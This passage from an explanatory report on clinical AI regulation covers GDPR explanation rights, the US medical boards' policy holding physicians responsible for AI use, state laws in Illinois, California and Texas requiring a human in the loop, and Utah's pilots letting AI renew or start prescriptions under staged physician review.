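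A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula alone wouldn't be enough. It suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

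For the man in the emergency department, such an explanation might be that his estimate would have been 14 percent without the second overdose on his record. That would help him notice that the overdose was someone else's, and a developer could calculate the figure even for an opaque model. But the GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions covered by Article 22. If the doctor's involvement takes his case outside that article, he may lose the legal right to this explanation, although she may still have a professional duty to give one.

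In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. That proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Responsibility without verification

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its April 2024 policy holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm (discussed in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). The policy isn't law, but boards can adopt its approach when they investigate complaints.

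The policy accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but she must still interpret the output and justify her own decision. Under the policy, following the AI without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well, and a doctor who departs from its advice should document why. If boards ask for a rationale in both cases, doctors at least have no reason to agree with the AI just to avoid paperwork.

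Ashoo, a physician, objects that doctors often can't verify the AI recommendations they must answer for. To check a language model's recommendation, a doctor has to confirm that its sources exist, that it interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. Confirming that the sources exist is fairly easy, but checking the conclusion may require the doctor to redo the analysis that the software was supposed to do for her. In one simulated test, junior clinicians detected only 15.8 percent of the false statements in AI-generated information.

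A board could account for this by asking whether a competent doctor would have caught the error with the time and information available. It could reasonably discipline a doctor who prescribed a drug despite an allergy stated in the record, but not one who missed a subtle fault in a model's training data. But boards usually have no power over the developer or the hospital's purchasing department, so a policy that holds the doctor responsible for every harm may mean that nobody investigates the people best able to prevent it.

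### States that require a human

Some states allow only licensed professionals to make certain decisions. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a psychologist and a psychiatrist could face different rules for the same software.

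In California, health insurers can use AI in their reviews, but it can't decide to deny, delay or change care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. Since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified professional may make that decision. Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, but since September 2025 they have had to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it.

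Illinois law keeps a human in the therapeutic conversation, while California law stops insurers from using software alone to refuse care. Neither requires the human to understand how the software reached its output. A therapist in Illinois could therefore read and approve an opaque model's treatment plan without knowing which facts had shaped it.

### Utah's pilots

Utah has instead suspended some licensing rules so that companies can test AI. Its first prescribing pilot, announced in January 2026, lets a system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians review the system's decisions before they take effect for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. They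 then check random samples.

The legal mechanism is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed. The state's licensing division agrees not to penalise the company for letting AI authorise renewals. It also agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. This is almost the opposite of the Federation's policy. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must report monthly how often physicians agreed with its system.

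In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that renewals require clinical judgement, because a doctor has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the treatment still works. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

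The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the AI asked about side effects and interactions and passed complex cases to a doctor. The system can't change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, and patients and pharmacists can request a physician's review. These safeguards are substantial, but physicians approve every renewal only in the first phase, and the board objected mainly to what would happen after that.

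In October, Utah went further and let AI start a treatment. The company Nolla Health's app photographs a patient's face, asks about his medical history and calculates an acne severity score, as Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, explains. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, for mild or moderate acne, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of oversight:

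| Stage | What the physician does | When the prescription takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription | After approval |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Before review |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Usually without review |

The pilot moves from sign-off to later review after only 100 patients, and stages this small can miss rare errors. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. With 500 error-free cases, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent, and with Doctronic's 1,250, to about 0.24 percent. These calculations assume the reviewers notice every error. An error rate of 0.6 percent might be acceptable if the errors led to skin irritation from an acne cream, but not if they could kill a patient.

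Utah can't waive federal law. Under the FDA's criteria, an app that analyses photographs for a medical purpose and recommends treatment directly to patients is a device. Nolla therefore needs Utah's permission and must also comply with the FDA's rules. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, which states have traditionally regulated through licensing.

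### The right to change a contribution

These rules commonly include a right to override, but none requires software to let a clinician change an input's contribution to the model's output. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest for clinicians because it requires that they be able to reverse an output, but that is an override and doesn't change the model's weights. The FDA's guidance describes outputs that a professional has "reviewed, revised, and finalized", but revising a draft treatment plan doesn't require access to the weights either.

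The closest thing to a legal right to modify a model's risk estimate is the patient's right to correct the data behind it. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, patients can have inaccurate personal data corrected, such as an overdose that belongs in another person's file. American patients can ask for similar amendments to their medical records. Neither right lets anyone change how much a factor, such as living with a sister, lowers the estimated risk.

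Changing the model for every patient may create new legal duties. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a hospital that substantially modifies a system can take on the developer's obligations. Setting the asthma term to zero for all patients might count as such a modification if the original assessment didn't allow for it. In the United States, a developer that significantly changes a regulated device may need a new FDA review unless the agency has approved the planned change in advance.

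A developer that wants to offer adjustable contributions can reduce this problem by including the controls in the design that regulators assess. The developer would have to specify who may use the controls, how much each contribution can change, and how the adjusted estimates perform. Regulators could then judge the controls by whether they make estimates safer. No current rule requires a developer to show this merely because a doctor can override the result.
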